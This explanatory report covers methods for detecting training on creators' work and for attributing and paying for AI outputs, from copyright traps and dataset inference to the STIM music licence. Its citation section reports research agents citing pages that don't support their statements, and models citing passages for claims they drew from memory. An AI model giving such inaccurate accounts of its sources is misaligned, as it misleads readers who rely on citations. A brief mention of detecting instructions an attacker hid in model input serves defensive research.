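The radioactivity test can wrongly indicate that a model trained on marked text. It compares how often the model predicts favoured tokens with the 50 per cent expected of a model that did not train on the text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking* points out that this expected rate may be too low for a model that writes much like the one that produced the text.

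A rightsholder can avoid that assumption by making many versions of a work, choosing one at random to publish, and keeping the others private as controls. Suppose Lind writes 100 versions of a verse that differ in harmless details and publishes one at random. Later she measures how well the suspect model predicts each version and calculates a p-value as Cooper and colleagues did with their control passages. If the model predicts the published version best, the p-value is 1/100.

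If the developer never used her verse, the published version is no more likely than any other to come first, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. This is true even if the model is good at predicting sad waltzes in general. To get a p-value of 0.001, she needs 999 private versions. She must also keep them secret until the test, because a developer could train on them if she released them earlier.

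This design doesn't require a watermark. Mapmakers used to add imaginary streets to catch copyists, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea in books, inserting invented sequences of words. They chose at random which traps went where, then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. Trap sentences of medium length were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Detection required sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75, meaning that the test scored a trap in the training data higher than one outside it 75 per cent of the time.

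A single trap gives only weak evidence at an AUC of 0.75. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect one trap about 24 per cent of the time, and an author would need about seven different traps to reach 80 per cent. A thousand copies of one 100-token trap come to about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. A news site could hide that much text in the code of its pages, but it would hardly fit in a song lyric. Larger models memorize more, so they may need fewer repetitions.

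Developers remove duplicate text before training, which would delete most copies of a planted passage. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes fuzzy traps to get around this. The rightsholder invents one passage and plants many slightly different versions of it, so a program that looks for exact copies misses them. The investigator then tests the model on the original passage, because a model can memorize a passage from near-copies.

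### Testing a collection without a mark

Most authors published their work before anyone suggested marking it. Membership inference, which needs no mark, uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. Dataset inference does this for a whole collection by adding up weak evidence from many documents.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes a test that a novelist could use if they suspect a developer of training a model on their books. The novelist collects about 100 passages from the books. A neutral arbiter with access to the model's token probabilities then compares how well the model predicts these passages and similar text that the developer can't have used. If the model predicts the novelist's passages consistently better, the arbiter concludes that the model was trained on them.

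Unpublished text that is similar enough to the published work is hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that authors rarely set aside unpublished work for comparison, and that even a slight difference between the published and unpublished sets can cause false positives. For example, an early draft is often clumsier than the published chapter, so a model would predict it less accurately even if it had trained on neither.

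Testing more text makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the average log-likelihood per token varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.3, and passages from the drafts are harder to predict than passages from the books by 0.05 on average. With 100 passages of each kind, the difference is 1.2 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. With 1,000 of each, it is 3.7 standard errors, and the p-value is about 1 in 10,000 even if the developer never used the books. A dishonest author could also choose unsuitable controls on purpose.

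*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference* therefore uses a language model to generate controls in the author's style. Generated text also differs from the author's, so the arbiter has to separate that difference from the effect of training. Banaei and colleagues' coin-flip experiment avoided this problem by choosing the control from each pair of documents at random.

Many companies hide their models' probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed collection and measures how much its completions of the rest change. It compares this change with the change for text the model can't have trained on. The method needs no probabilities, but it works only if the company lets outsiders fine-tune its model, and it still depends on good controls.

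### Signed records

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for attaching a history to a file. The record, called a Content Credential, can include where an image came from, what made it and how someone edited it. The program or device that writes the record signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key to see whether the record or the file has changed since.

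A company's product usually signs the record. OpenAI signs the images its models generate, and Claude signs supported files that it creates or processes. Some cameras sign photographs as they take them, as does the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phone, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*.

A file can easily lose its signed metadata record when it is uploaded, downloaded, resized, converted to another format or captured in a screenshot, among other causes OpenAI lists. OpenAI therefore also uses a SynthID watermark, which carries less information but can survive a screenshot that removes the record. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the file.

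A valid signature can also accompany a false record. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image whose credentials describe it as an unedited phone photograph. The signature proves which key signed the file, so the record is only as trustworthy as the device that holds the key.

Unlike a watermark, a signed record can name a person. That would help an illustrator who wants credit, but it can endanger someone who needs to stay anonymous. Masnick, writing for Techdirt in August 2026, describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker enters her name when she installs editing software. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters without realizing that the file may identify her.

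A signed record for a generated song could show which program made the song and which edits came later. It couldn't list the recordings that shaped the song, because the program that signs the file has no such list.

### From presence to effect

For Lind, the strongest of these methods would be to publish one randomly chosen version of "Salt Road" and keep the others private, because the random choice fixes the rate of false alarms for any model. Dataset inference could be nearly as convincing if she had equally good controls, which she probably doesn't. An output watermark or a signed record on "Grey Ferry" would give no evidence about whether the developer trained on her song.

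A very small p-value would not measure how much a songwriter contributed to a model's output. If a model picks favoured tokens 52 per cent of the time, z is 4 for 10,000 contexts and 8 for 40,000, although the model has learned the mark equally well. A payment scheme based on these scores would pay more for longer catalogues. A model may also learn a nonsense trap perfectly because it occurred a thousand times, while the verse next to it has no measurable effect on any song.

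Her test compares different versions of a verse in one model, so it can't replace the retraining experiment that would show whether "Grey Ferry" depends on the verse.

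## Contributions supplied when the output is generated

Testing a contribution that arrives after training doesn't require retraining the model. Anyone who can run the model can delete a retrieved document or the user's prompt from the input and measure how the probability of the same output changes. The parameters stay the same, so differences between training runs can't affect the comparison. But removing a contribution can still show almost no effect when several documents repeat the same information, or when the model already learned it during training.

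Suppose a chatbot retrieves five documents about Marta Lind and writes "Lind learned the melody from her grandmother." The model gives this sentence a probability of 0.3 with all five documents and 0.003 without one of them, an interview with Lind. The interview's counterfactual effect on the log-likelihood is ln(0.3/0.003), or about 4.6. If another of the five, a fan's blog, told the same story, deleting either document alone would have little effect on the probability. The result also describes only the model, not the whole system, because without the interview the search program might have supplied a sixth document with the same story.

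### Removing sources at random

With five documents, five extra runs measure every leave-one-out effect. An input split into sentences may need hundreds. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs in five steps:

1. Split the input into sources, usually sentences, and let the model generate an answer.
2. Keep each source with a probability of one half and delete the others.
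3. Calculate the probability p that the model would give the same answer from what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 32 to 256 random subsets.
5. Fit a linear equation that predicts log[p/(1 − p)] from which sources were present. Each source's weight in the equation is its score.

For a long answer, p is tiny, so the quantity in step 5 is almost the same as the log-likelihood. The fitted equation is a datamodel for the input instead of the training data, so if either the interview or the blog would be enough on its own, each gets about half of the full effect.

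In one example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences using only 32 subsets of them. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. As with datamodels, the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which works if only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects. In tests on summaries and question answering with two small models, the method with 32 subsets matched or beat scores based on gradients, text similarity or the model's internal attention to each sentence. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the input, the method ranked it first more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is an easy case because a successful attack has one dominant cause.

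Long conversations with AI agents are harder to analyze. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied the method to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 subsets. This took 64 passes through the conversation per analysis, compared with one for methods that use the model's attention. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates leave-one-out effects directly and saves computation by reusing earlier calculations, substituting a smaller model, and testing large blocks of text before the sentences inside them.

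These shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy, but *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves one for its method under an extra assumption. The method gives every token a setting between 0 (present) and 1 (absent). One backward pass through the model gives the exact rate at which the output's score changes with each setting. The method estimates the higher-order terms by changing all the settings together in random directions, then directly tests the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

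The number of model evaluations grows with √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Leaving out constant factors, this means about 15 evaluations for an error of 0.1 and 215 for 0.01, although each takes more work than an ordinary run. This result relies on the stability condition that Gunn used for training data, which requires higher-order terms to shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this condition in a model with about a billion parameters. Whether the condition holds also depends on how the software makes a token "partly absent", and researchers have no standard way to do that.

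### What a citation shows

Many chatbots cite the documents they retrieve. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the model also used the document to construct the answer.

Many citations fail the easier test. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. For the leading commercial models, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the statement only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. More searching reduced support, from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The scoring was strict, because it checked each citation against all the uncited sentences before it in the passage and counted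 uncertain cases as failures. The researchers built the agents themselves, so the figures don't describe the companies' own research products.

Tests of those products gave better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. In a second benchmark it quotes, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers couldn't use the cited sources to verify 10 to 20 per cent of the claims in financial reports. One report dated the end of a British competition inquiry to February 2024, but the government page it cited gave 3 November.

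Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested faithfulness by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that reported the false fact had relied on the passages, and one that repeated the original had relied on memory. Across six open models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the testable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims taken from the passages.

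The rate depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model with about 7 billion parameters, it was 4.6 per cent for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 16.3 per cent for shifts of 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of all cases, the output of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, included both dates and an objection to the source.

Automatic checks of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding the claims that came from memory. Leave-one-out scores did only slightly better, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67. One reason is that the passage and the model's memory can each be enough to produce the answer. If both contain the date 1987, deleting the passage leaves the answer at 1987, but changing the passage's date to 1957 may change the answer to 1957. Two counterfactual tests can therefore give different results for whether the answer depends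 on the passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that adding a few words of a model's answer to another document can change which document the model cites. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they appended four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Citations switched in this way for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original model, though the experiment could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points.

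This shows that the choice of citation depends partly on matching words. The one-in-seven rate of unfaithful citations may not hold for ordinary passages, which contain no planted text. Both papers tested open models with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the rates for commercial systems remain unknown.

### A rule for when to give credit

A system could guarantee credit to every document that matters significantly, instead of measuring how much each one matters. Livni, Moran, Nissim and Pabbaraju proposed such a rule in 2024 and called it counterfactual credit attribution. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies it to language models that use a collection of documents when they generate output.

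The system produces a text and a list of credited documents. For each document, let P be the distribution of texts in the cases where the system doesn't credit it, and Q the distribution if the document had never been in the collection. Unless the system always credits the document, every possible set of texts E must satisfy

P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ and Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no text may be more than about 10.5 per cent more probable under one distribution than under the other. An uncredited document can therefore have only a small effect on the probability of any output. Credit is all or nothing, so the rule does not measure how much a document contributed. A system can also satisfy the rule by crediting every document, but readers could not then tell which ones affected the output.

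A natural design applies the rule to each token and credits every document that any token credits. Cohen and Zhang prove that this can fail completely. Their example has one document and two tokens, a and b:

1. The first token is a with probability p and b otherwise, with or without the document. The system gives no credit.
2. After a, the system with the document writes a half of the time and credits the document, and writes b the other half without credit. Without the document, it always writes b.
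3. After b, the system always writes a. If it has the document, it always credits it.

Every step obeys the rule exactly. After a, the uncredited token is always b, as it would be without the document. After b, the system always credits the document, so the rule makes no demand. With p = 0.01, the complete texts have these probabilities:

| Text | With the document | Credited? | Without the document |
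|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.005 | Yes | 0 |
| ab | 0.005 | No | 0.01 |
| ba | 0.99 | Yes | 0.99 |

Whenever the system gives no credit, the text is "ab". Without the document, "ab" would appear with probability p = 1/100. The ratio between these two probabilities grows without limit as p shrinks, so no fixed ε and δ below 1 cover every case.

Unnecessary credit can weaken the guarantee, and it causes most of the trouble here. The document has no effect on the probability of "ba", but crediting it there removes nearly all the ordinary texts from the uncredited group. If the system stopped crediting the document for "ba", 99.5 per cent of the uncredited texts would be "ba" and 0.5 per cent would be "ab". Without the document, the figures are 99 and 1 per cent, so neither text's probability would differ by more than a factor of about 2.

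Cohen and Zhang also study adding credit to an existing model through a wrapper program, which can sample the model's tokens and query their probabilities but can't inspect the model's internals. The wrapper must leave the distribution of texts unchanged, satisfy the rule with δ = 0, and credit documents hardly more often than necessary. In the worst case, the number of queries it makes grows exponentially with the length of the text.

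The proof uses models that write random binary digits. The one document matters only if the first ℓ digits match a secret string, in which case it makes the last digit more likely to be 1. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the secret string followed by 0 becomes half as likely as it would be without the document. The wrapper can't change the texts, only which of them count as uncredited. With ε = 0, it can restore that longer string to its normal frequency among the uncredited texts only by crediting the document for half of all texts. Once the digits depart from the secret string, the wrapper doesn't have to credit the document at all.

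A working wrapper would therefore reveal the secret string, because anyone could extend a prompt one digit at a time and check whether the credit continued. Someone with only the model would have to guess among more than 10¹⁵ possible strings of 50 digits, so no wrapper can work with few queries.

This is a worst case for wrappers without access to the model's internals, and a small positive δ might avoid it. The example is also evidence against the rule itself, which requires credit half the time even though the document changes the output less than once in 2^ℓ texts. Cohen and Zhang say the rule may not be a good definition of credit.

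### Keeping contributors apart

A developer can also design a system to make its contributors easier to separate. The simplest way is to record what the model received. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) proposes logging every request for a creator's content and dividing revenue by the type of request and the number of bytes served. This measures access, so a long document that the model ignored would earn more than a short one that determined the answer.

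In music, a service could generate each song from a few licensed recordings chosen for that request, which is called attribution by design. If the service used "Salt Road" as a reference for "Grey Ferry", its log would list Lind and would be an exact record of the references used. To measure how much "Salt Road" affected the song, an engineer would still have to swap in another recording and see what changed. One of the two music generators that Kim, Kim and colleagues compared made songs that also resembled unrelated prompts. Whatever makes those songs sound alike comes from the model and its training, and a log of references doesn't include the musicians whose work the model was trained on.

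FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, separates contributors during training. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to some of several interchangeable blocks, called experts. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a public model on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so all the experts learn to work with the same model and no owner has to share data. The researchers simulated seven owners, with datasets such as news, code and mathematics, and trained each expert on 50 billion tokens.

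Deleting an expert and its entry in the router removes what the model learned from that owner's data. Because the experts train separately, the result is the model that would have existed if the owner had never joined, apart from an optional final adjustment of the router. Each owner's counterfactual effect can therefore be measured without retraining. Seven experts form only 128 combinations, so calculating exact Shapley values is also feasible.

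When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. But much of the news-writing ability was in the public model, which is not a removable part. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing and the full model 80.7, although the researchers had filtered news articles out of the public data. The difference was larger in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5.

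The people who wrote the trillion public tokens have no expert of their own, and neither do the people whose text shaped the shared layers, so switching experts on or off can't measure their part. Each expert also represents a whole dataset, so a newspaper would need another method to divide credit among its reporters, and Lind's 400-token lyric is far too short to train an expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces full-size experts with smaller ones that need less memory, which would allow experts for more data owners but not for every songwriter.

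### The person who wrote the prompt

A user's prompt can also be removed, and Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn the difference into a fraction. Let x be the prompt and y the text. The information in the text is I(y) = −log p(y), which is large when the model finds the text surprising. The human contribution is

φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

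If a text has an information content of 100 nats without the prompt and 40 nats with it, φ is 0.6. The model can use the prompt only because of what it learned from the people who wrote its training data. They therefore contributed to the 0.6 as well, and the remaining 0.4 does not measure their share.

Xie and colleagues had models write news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The prompts ranged from a full human draft to polish, through a summary and a title, to only a subject, and the scores for human contribution fell in that order. People who compared pairs of texts agreed with the score 95.93 per cent of the time about which text involved more human contribution. However, the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the result gives little evidence about close cases.

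Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, raised the score by adding eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, to a request that gave only a title, and asking the model to copy them into the article. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.75, higher than the average for articles written from a summary of the key ideas. The score also depended on which prompt the evaluator received. For one model, the same articles averaged 0.85 when that prompt included the codes and 0.15 when it did not.

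This is because the score weights each part of a text by how surprising it is. Suppose an article contains 400 nats of information and scores 0.40, and the codes add 100 nats and score 0.95. The combined score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. The user did supply the codes, as a defender of the measure could point out, but the objection is that it rewards anything hard to guess and easy to copy. Xie and colleagues themselves warn against equating information with creativity or originality.

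The measure can also understate a user's contribution. If a user generates 100 versions of a song and keeps the best, the choice can make that version at most 100 times as probable, which is a contribution of at most 4.6 nats. For lyrics that carry 400 nats, that is about 1 per cent, however well the user chooses.

A transcript also doesn't show who wrote the prompt. Suppose the user's true contribution is 0.8 if they wrote the prompt and zero if they pasted it from another chatbot. A method that uses only the prompt and the output must give both cases the same score, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. Amin and colleagues conclude that a claim about one person's contribution needs evidence of the process, such as drafts and revision histories.

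If drafts are available, a researcher can count edits. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) measures the fraction of an AI draft's sentences that survive in the final version and the fraction of the final sentences that are new human work. Such counts are easy to check, but they measure effort poorly. An expert might spend a day deciding to insert the word "not", which would count as a one-word change. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that a small change can take a lot of judgment, while a large one may be mechanical.

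## Paying people by measured influence

A Swedish rights organisation has already written influence scores into a music licence, and several companies offer such scores to other rightsholders. The companies promise that musicians will earn money when their work influences an AI-generated song, but say little in public about how they calculate influence. Even if the scores are calculated honestly, authors may earn less after a developer trains its model further on their work. Other ways of paying people avoid this problem because they don't depend on influence.

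### The Swedish licence

In September 2025, STIM, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Sweden, launched a licence for AI companies. The first to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs and covers.

STIM splits the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, and the payment for generated music according to which works influenced that music. If the influence scores prove unreliable, STIM will instead divide the second payment according to how the service used the works in training.

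Suppose the licence covers 10,000 works, including Marta Lind's "Salt Road", and a service pays 500,000 kronor for training and another 500,000 for generated music. Lind gets 50 kronor from the first payment, whatever the model learned from her song. If the scores attribute 0.2 per cent of the total influence to "Salt Road", she gets 1,000 kronor from the second. If STIM rejects the scores and the fallback treats all works alike, she gets 50 instead. Most of her income therefore depends on whether the scores are right.

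STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to hire a STIM-approved attribution provider and to report which works influenced the generated music and to what extent. STIM's preferred provider is a start-up called Sureel. *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of societies like STIM, states that Sureel can trace each output to the works that influenced it, making revenues "auditable in real time". STIM is more cautious, calling attribution "relatively new and untested". At first it will ask for the analyses only once a month, partly to evaluate the technology.

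The pilot is also smaller than it first appeared. According to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, the Songfox licence covers only rightsholders whom STIM has specifically consulted and who own both the song and the recording. Desmarais (2025) had reported for Euronews that STIM signed the agreement on behalf of its 100,000 artists.

### What the companies measure

Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*, Warner describes the technology as creating "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into parts and tracing how AI models use them. Tracing could mean measuring a counterfactual effect, comparing gradients or measuring resemblance, and who gets paid for "Grey Ferry" would depend on the method. Lind would earn well under a measure of resemblance, but Idris Bell's electronic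 track would earn something only under a measure of dependence.

Musical AI, another start-up, signed an agreement in July 2026 with SOCAN, a Canadian society with more than 200,000 members. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), Musical AI's software isolates the influence of each source recording on an AI output and produces a report that can be used in royalty calculations. This description does not define "influence" either. Keating and colleagues list STIM, SOCAN, Sureel and the music company Soundverse among those calling for payment in proportion to influence.

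Sony's work is at an earlier stage. Sony AI's *Protecting creators rights in the age of AI* describes it as research towards "blueprints" for future tools and mentions three papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Attribution-by-design* (2025) instead proposes basing royalties on the recordings that a system uses as references for each song.

Published research gives some idea of how accurate commercial scores are likely to be. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), a review of the methods for the CSPLA, a council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright, cites a test on a fairly small music dataset. In that test, scores from TRAK, a gradient-based method, had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the results of retraining.

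Farchy and Blain compare three approaches:

- **Causal methods** retrain or alter the model. They consider the Shapley value the fairest of these in theory but far too expensive for large models.
- **Similarity methods** compare an output with the training data. They need little computation, and in tests on images they found the true source much more often than chance would. But they also gave credit to many images that had not directly contributed.
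- **Marking methods** put a watermark in the training data and look for it in the output, so they can't help with models that developers have already trained.

Farchy and Blain's example of marking is ProMark, which divides the training images into groups, such as one for each concept or artist, and gives each group its own watermark. They go too far when they count a watermark in a generated image as direct proof of causation. The model may have learned to put a certain mark on every lighthouse it draws, and it might have drawn the same lighthouse without the marked images.

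If scoring an output costs as much as the service earns from it, there is also no money left to share with contributors. Farchy and Blain conclude that the methods can't work for general-purpose models, where any one catalogue has little effect, but might work for specialised models trained on a known and limited set of works. Newer methods such as MAGIC have since made scores for fine-tuning far more accurate, but nobody has shown that they work for pretraining.

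### How further training can lower the payments

All these schemes assume that an author's score rises as a model uses their work more. Keating and colleagues found that the score can fall instead, even when an independent body calculates it honestly from authentic data.

The researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 as books whose authors the developer must pay and 5 as free to use, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The independent body then used either TRAK or LoGra to divide an imaginary dollar for the model's outputs. Before any further training, the authors received $0.72 under both methods.

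The researchers then trained the model further on the authors' books. In some versions, they also used unlearning to make the model worse at predicting the free books. They measured how often the model correctly predicted the next character in passages from the authors' books that it had not trained on. They also asked another language model to judge which of the 20 books each output sounded like.

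| Further training | Authors' part of $1, TRAK | Authors' part of $1, LoGra | Next character correct | Judge chose the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| On the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Same, with mild unlearning of the free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Same, with stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

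In the last row, the authors' payment under TRAK fell by almost two thirds, although the judge recognised the books' style more often. One author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent.

This happens because both methods compare gradients, and a text the model has learned well has a small gradient. If further training raises the probability p of the correct token from 0.70 to 0.95 on an author's text, the factor 1 − p in the gradient falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Unlearning the free books makes the model worse at predicting them, which increases their gradients and moves them up the ranking. Payments fell much less with LoGra than with TRAK, so the size of the problem depends on the method.

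The experiment is weaker evidence that a developer would want to do this. The largest cut in payments came with a drop of almost 20 percentage points in accuracy, and few companies would release a model that much worse. Keating and colleagues suspect that training on the authors' books alone lowered accuracy because the model overfitted, meaning it learned the training passages too closely and became worse at predicting new ones. Training on the books alone is the version closest to ordinary practice, and it cut payments by only 9 per cent under TRAK and 7 per cent under LoGra.

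The model also had only about 11 million parameters, and the researchers have not yet reported results for models of ordinary size. They didn't retrain it without the authors' books, so it is unclear whether the authors' counterfactual effect rose while their pay fell. A recognisable style suggests that this effect did not fall by two thirds.

The starting figure of $0.72 isn't evidence that the scores were accurate. Paying equally for each of the 20 books would have given the authors $0.75. A perfect attribution method would probably have given them about the same, because the prompts came equally from all 20 books.

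The result still matters for contracts, because a developer could lower authors' pay without intending to. A company might fine-tune a model on an author's books to improve its writing, and an auditor who saw the payments fall couldn't tell whether the company had meant to lower them. STIM's terms offer some protection because a licensee needs a new licence for any further training. STIM could then charge again, but the new licence wouldn't make the scores more accurate.

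A better safeguard is to set the total payment before anyone calculates a score. Farchy and Blain divide the problem into three steps: decide which of a company's revenues count, decide what part of them goes to creators, and distribute that part among the works. They find attribution methods most promising for the third step. If creators as a group receive a fixed part of revenue and none of it goes to the free books, the developer saves nothing by lowering the authors' scores. Changing the scores could still move money from one author to another, so a developer that owned some of the paid works would have a reason to change them.

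### Contributors and the choice of method

Contributors can exploit the same weakness. Keating and colleagues cite research in which data that a model predicted badly received higher payments. A dishonest contributor could therefore profit by deliberately supplying material the model would predict badly. An honest musician with very unusual recordings might be overpaid for the same reason.

People can also exploit rules that ignore influence. When every work earns the same amount for training, someone who registers 200 short tracks earns 200 times as much as Lind does for "Salt Road". A society can limit this by checking registrations or setting a minimum length.

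Whoever chooses the attribution method has power too. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform serving the wider industry. But Warner owns a large catalogue, so it could earn more under one method than another. There is no evidence that Warner has influenced any scores, but it could benefit without falsifying them. Schoenegger and Roth found that published methods rank the same documents very differently, so a reasonable technical choice could move money towards one catalogue.

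An independent test could reduce this risk. STIM could require a linear datamodeling score, calculated by retraining a model on random parts of the licensed catalogue. The retraining would be affordable for a small specialised model. STIM could publish the results before any money depended on them, so that rightsholders would at least know how much error they were accepting.

### Paying without measuring influence

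Some AI companies argue that detailed attribution is unrealistic, according to Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026). Even if they are right, they could still pay creators, because several common forms of payment need no causal measurement.

The simplest scheme is a flat licence that pays for each work in the training data. Farchy and Blain report that the image bank Shutterstock paid contributors an average of $0.0078 per image every six months, so someone with 200 photographs would receive about $1.56. Under a similar agreement between the music publisher Kobalt and the AI company ElevenLabs, songwriters share a royalty pool according to how many of their works the company used for training, with some further weighting. These payments require only an accurate list of works. But a flat rate per image pays the same for a photograph from which the model learned something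 rare as for one of a thousand near-identical sunsets.

A licence can also charge more for some services than for others. Farchy and Blain recommend three levels, with the lowest rate for general-purpose models, a higher rate for specialised cultural tools that don't compete with artists, and the highest for systems that generate rival songs or illustrations. The French music society SACEM similarly charges a hairdresser who plays background music a much lower percentage of revenue than a nightclub. Farchy and Blain reject charging by training stage, because a company could buy works at the low rate for pretraining and then secretly use them for fine-tuning. Charging by purpose avoids that problem, but the rates would still come from bargaining.

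Paying people by use only works if the uses can be counted. In France, devices in a sample of 120 nightclubs record which songs are played, and royalties are based on the count. An AI service could similarly count and pay for the recordings it uses as references, but musicians whose work only helped to train the model would need a separate payment.

Researchers may also be able to estimate what a whole category of works is worth by studying customers instead of the model. Farchy and Blain describe a Swiss calculation of what Google owes the press for showing news in search results. It started with a market of 1 billion francs, attributed 55 per cent of that to news-related searches, and used an experiment to estimate that 70 per cent of the news-related portion would disappear without press content. Giving the press 40 per cent of that last amount produced a figure of 154 million francs.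 Farchy and Blain consider the method open to dispute, and the 40 per cent is a judgment about fairness that can't be determined by experiment.

A music service could run a similar experiment by giving some customers a model trained only on public-domain recordings and counting how many cancel. This is a causal measurement, but it needs only one extra model for the entire licensed catalogue. The result would help set the total payment but not divide it among 10,000 works.

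A levy goes further and removes the need for a licence or a list. Farchy and Blain suggest exploring a tax on AI companies' turnover, with the money reserved for culture, or a fund to support human creation. Such a fund could help people whose work AI has displaced, whether or not a developer trained on anything they made. Translators in France, for example, have seen rates fall from around €21 a page to €17 or €18. But payment would no longer be linked to each creator's own work, and if the levy also replaced licensing, creators would lose the right to refuse.

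Wührl and colleagues propose that creators, users, publishers and AI companies negotiate separate rules for each field, then test whether those rules achieve what the parties wanted. Novelists could then insist on credit while stock photographers accept a flat fee. But a large publisher or platform has more bargaining power than a single author because it can afford lawyers that the author can't. Wührl and colleagues also note that companies standing between authors and readers may want to keep as much of the money as possible.

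That conflict has already reached the music industry. Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against AI music companies in late 2025, in deals that generally move towards licensed training data, and that Universal lets its artists choose whether to take part. In October 2026, the American Federation of Musicians began campaigning for consent, credit and payment when labels license recordings to AI companies. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), which supports the union, questions whether owning a recording gives a label the right to license the performances in it. Even a perfect influence score for "Salt Road" would not settle that dispute, because it would not determine how to divide the money among the label, Lind and the musicians who played on the recording.

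## What courts and regulators can do with the measurements

In copyright cases, courts mostly ask whether someone copied protected expression. The percentage of a song that comes from an earlier one matters only when they work out how much the infringer owes. Because of this, extraction tests have already helped decide cases. The main rulings so far have not relied on influence scores.

### What each rule asks

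To win a claim over "Grey Ferry", Marta Lind would have to show that it derives from "Salt Road" and resembles the parts of her song that copyright protects. She would have to show dependence because a person who writes the same tune independently doesn't infringe. Courts usually infer dependence from access to the earlier work and from similarities that are hard to explain by coincidence, rather than measuring it.

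The second point would probably defeat her claim to the chorus, because its melody is an old folk tune that nobody owns. She could claim only what she added, such as her lyrics. An attribution score for her recording doesn't separate what she wrote from what she borrowed. "Grey Ferry" depends on Idris Bell's electronic track but sounds nothing like it. He could therefore object to the copying of his track for training, but not to the song.

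| Legal question | What the court needs to know |
|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work for training? | Presence |
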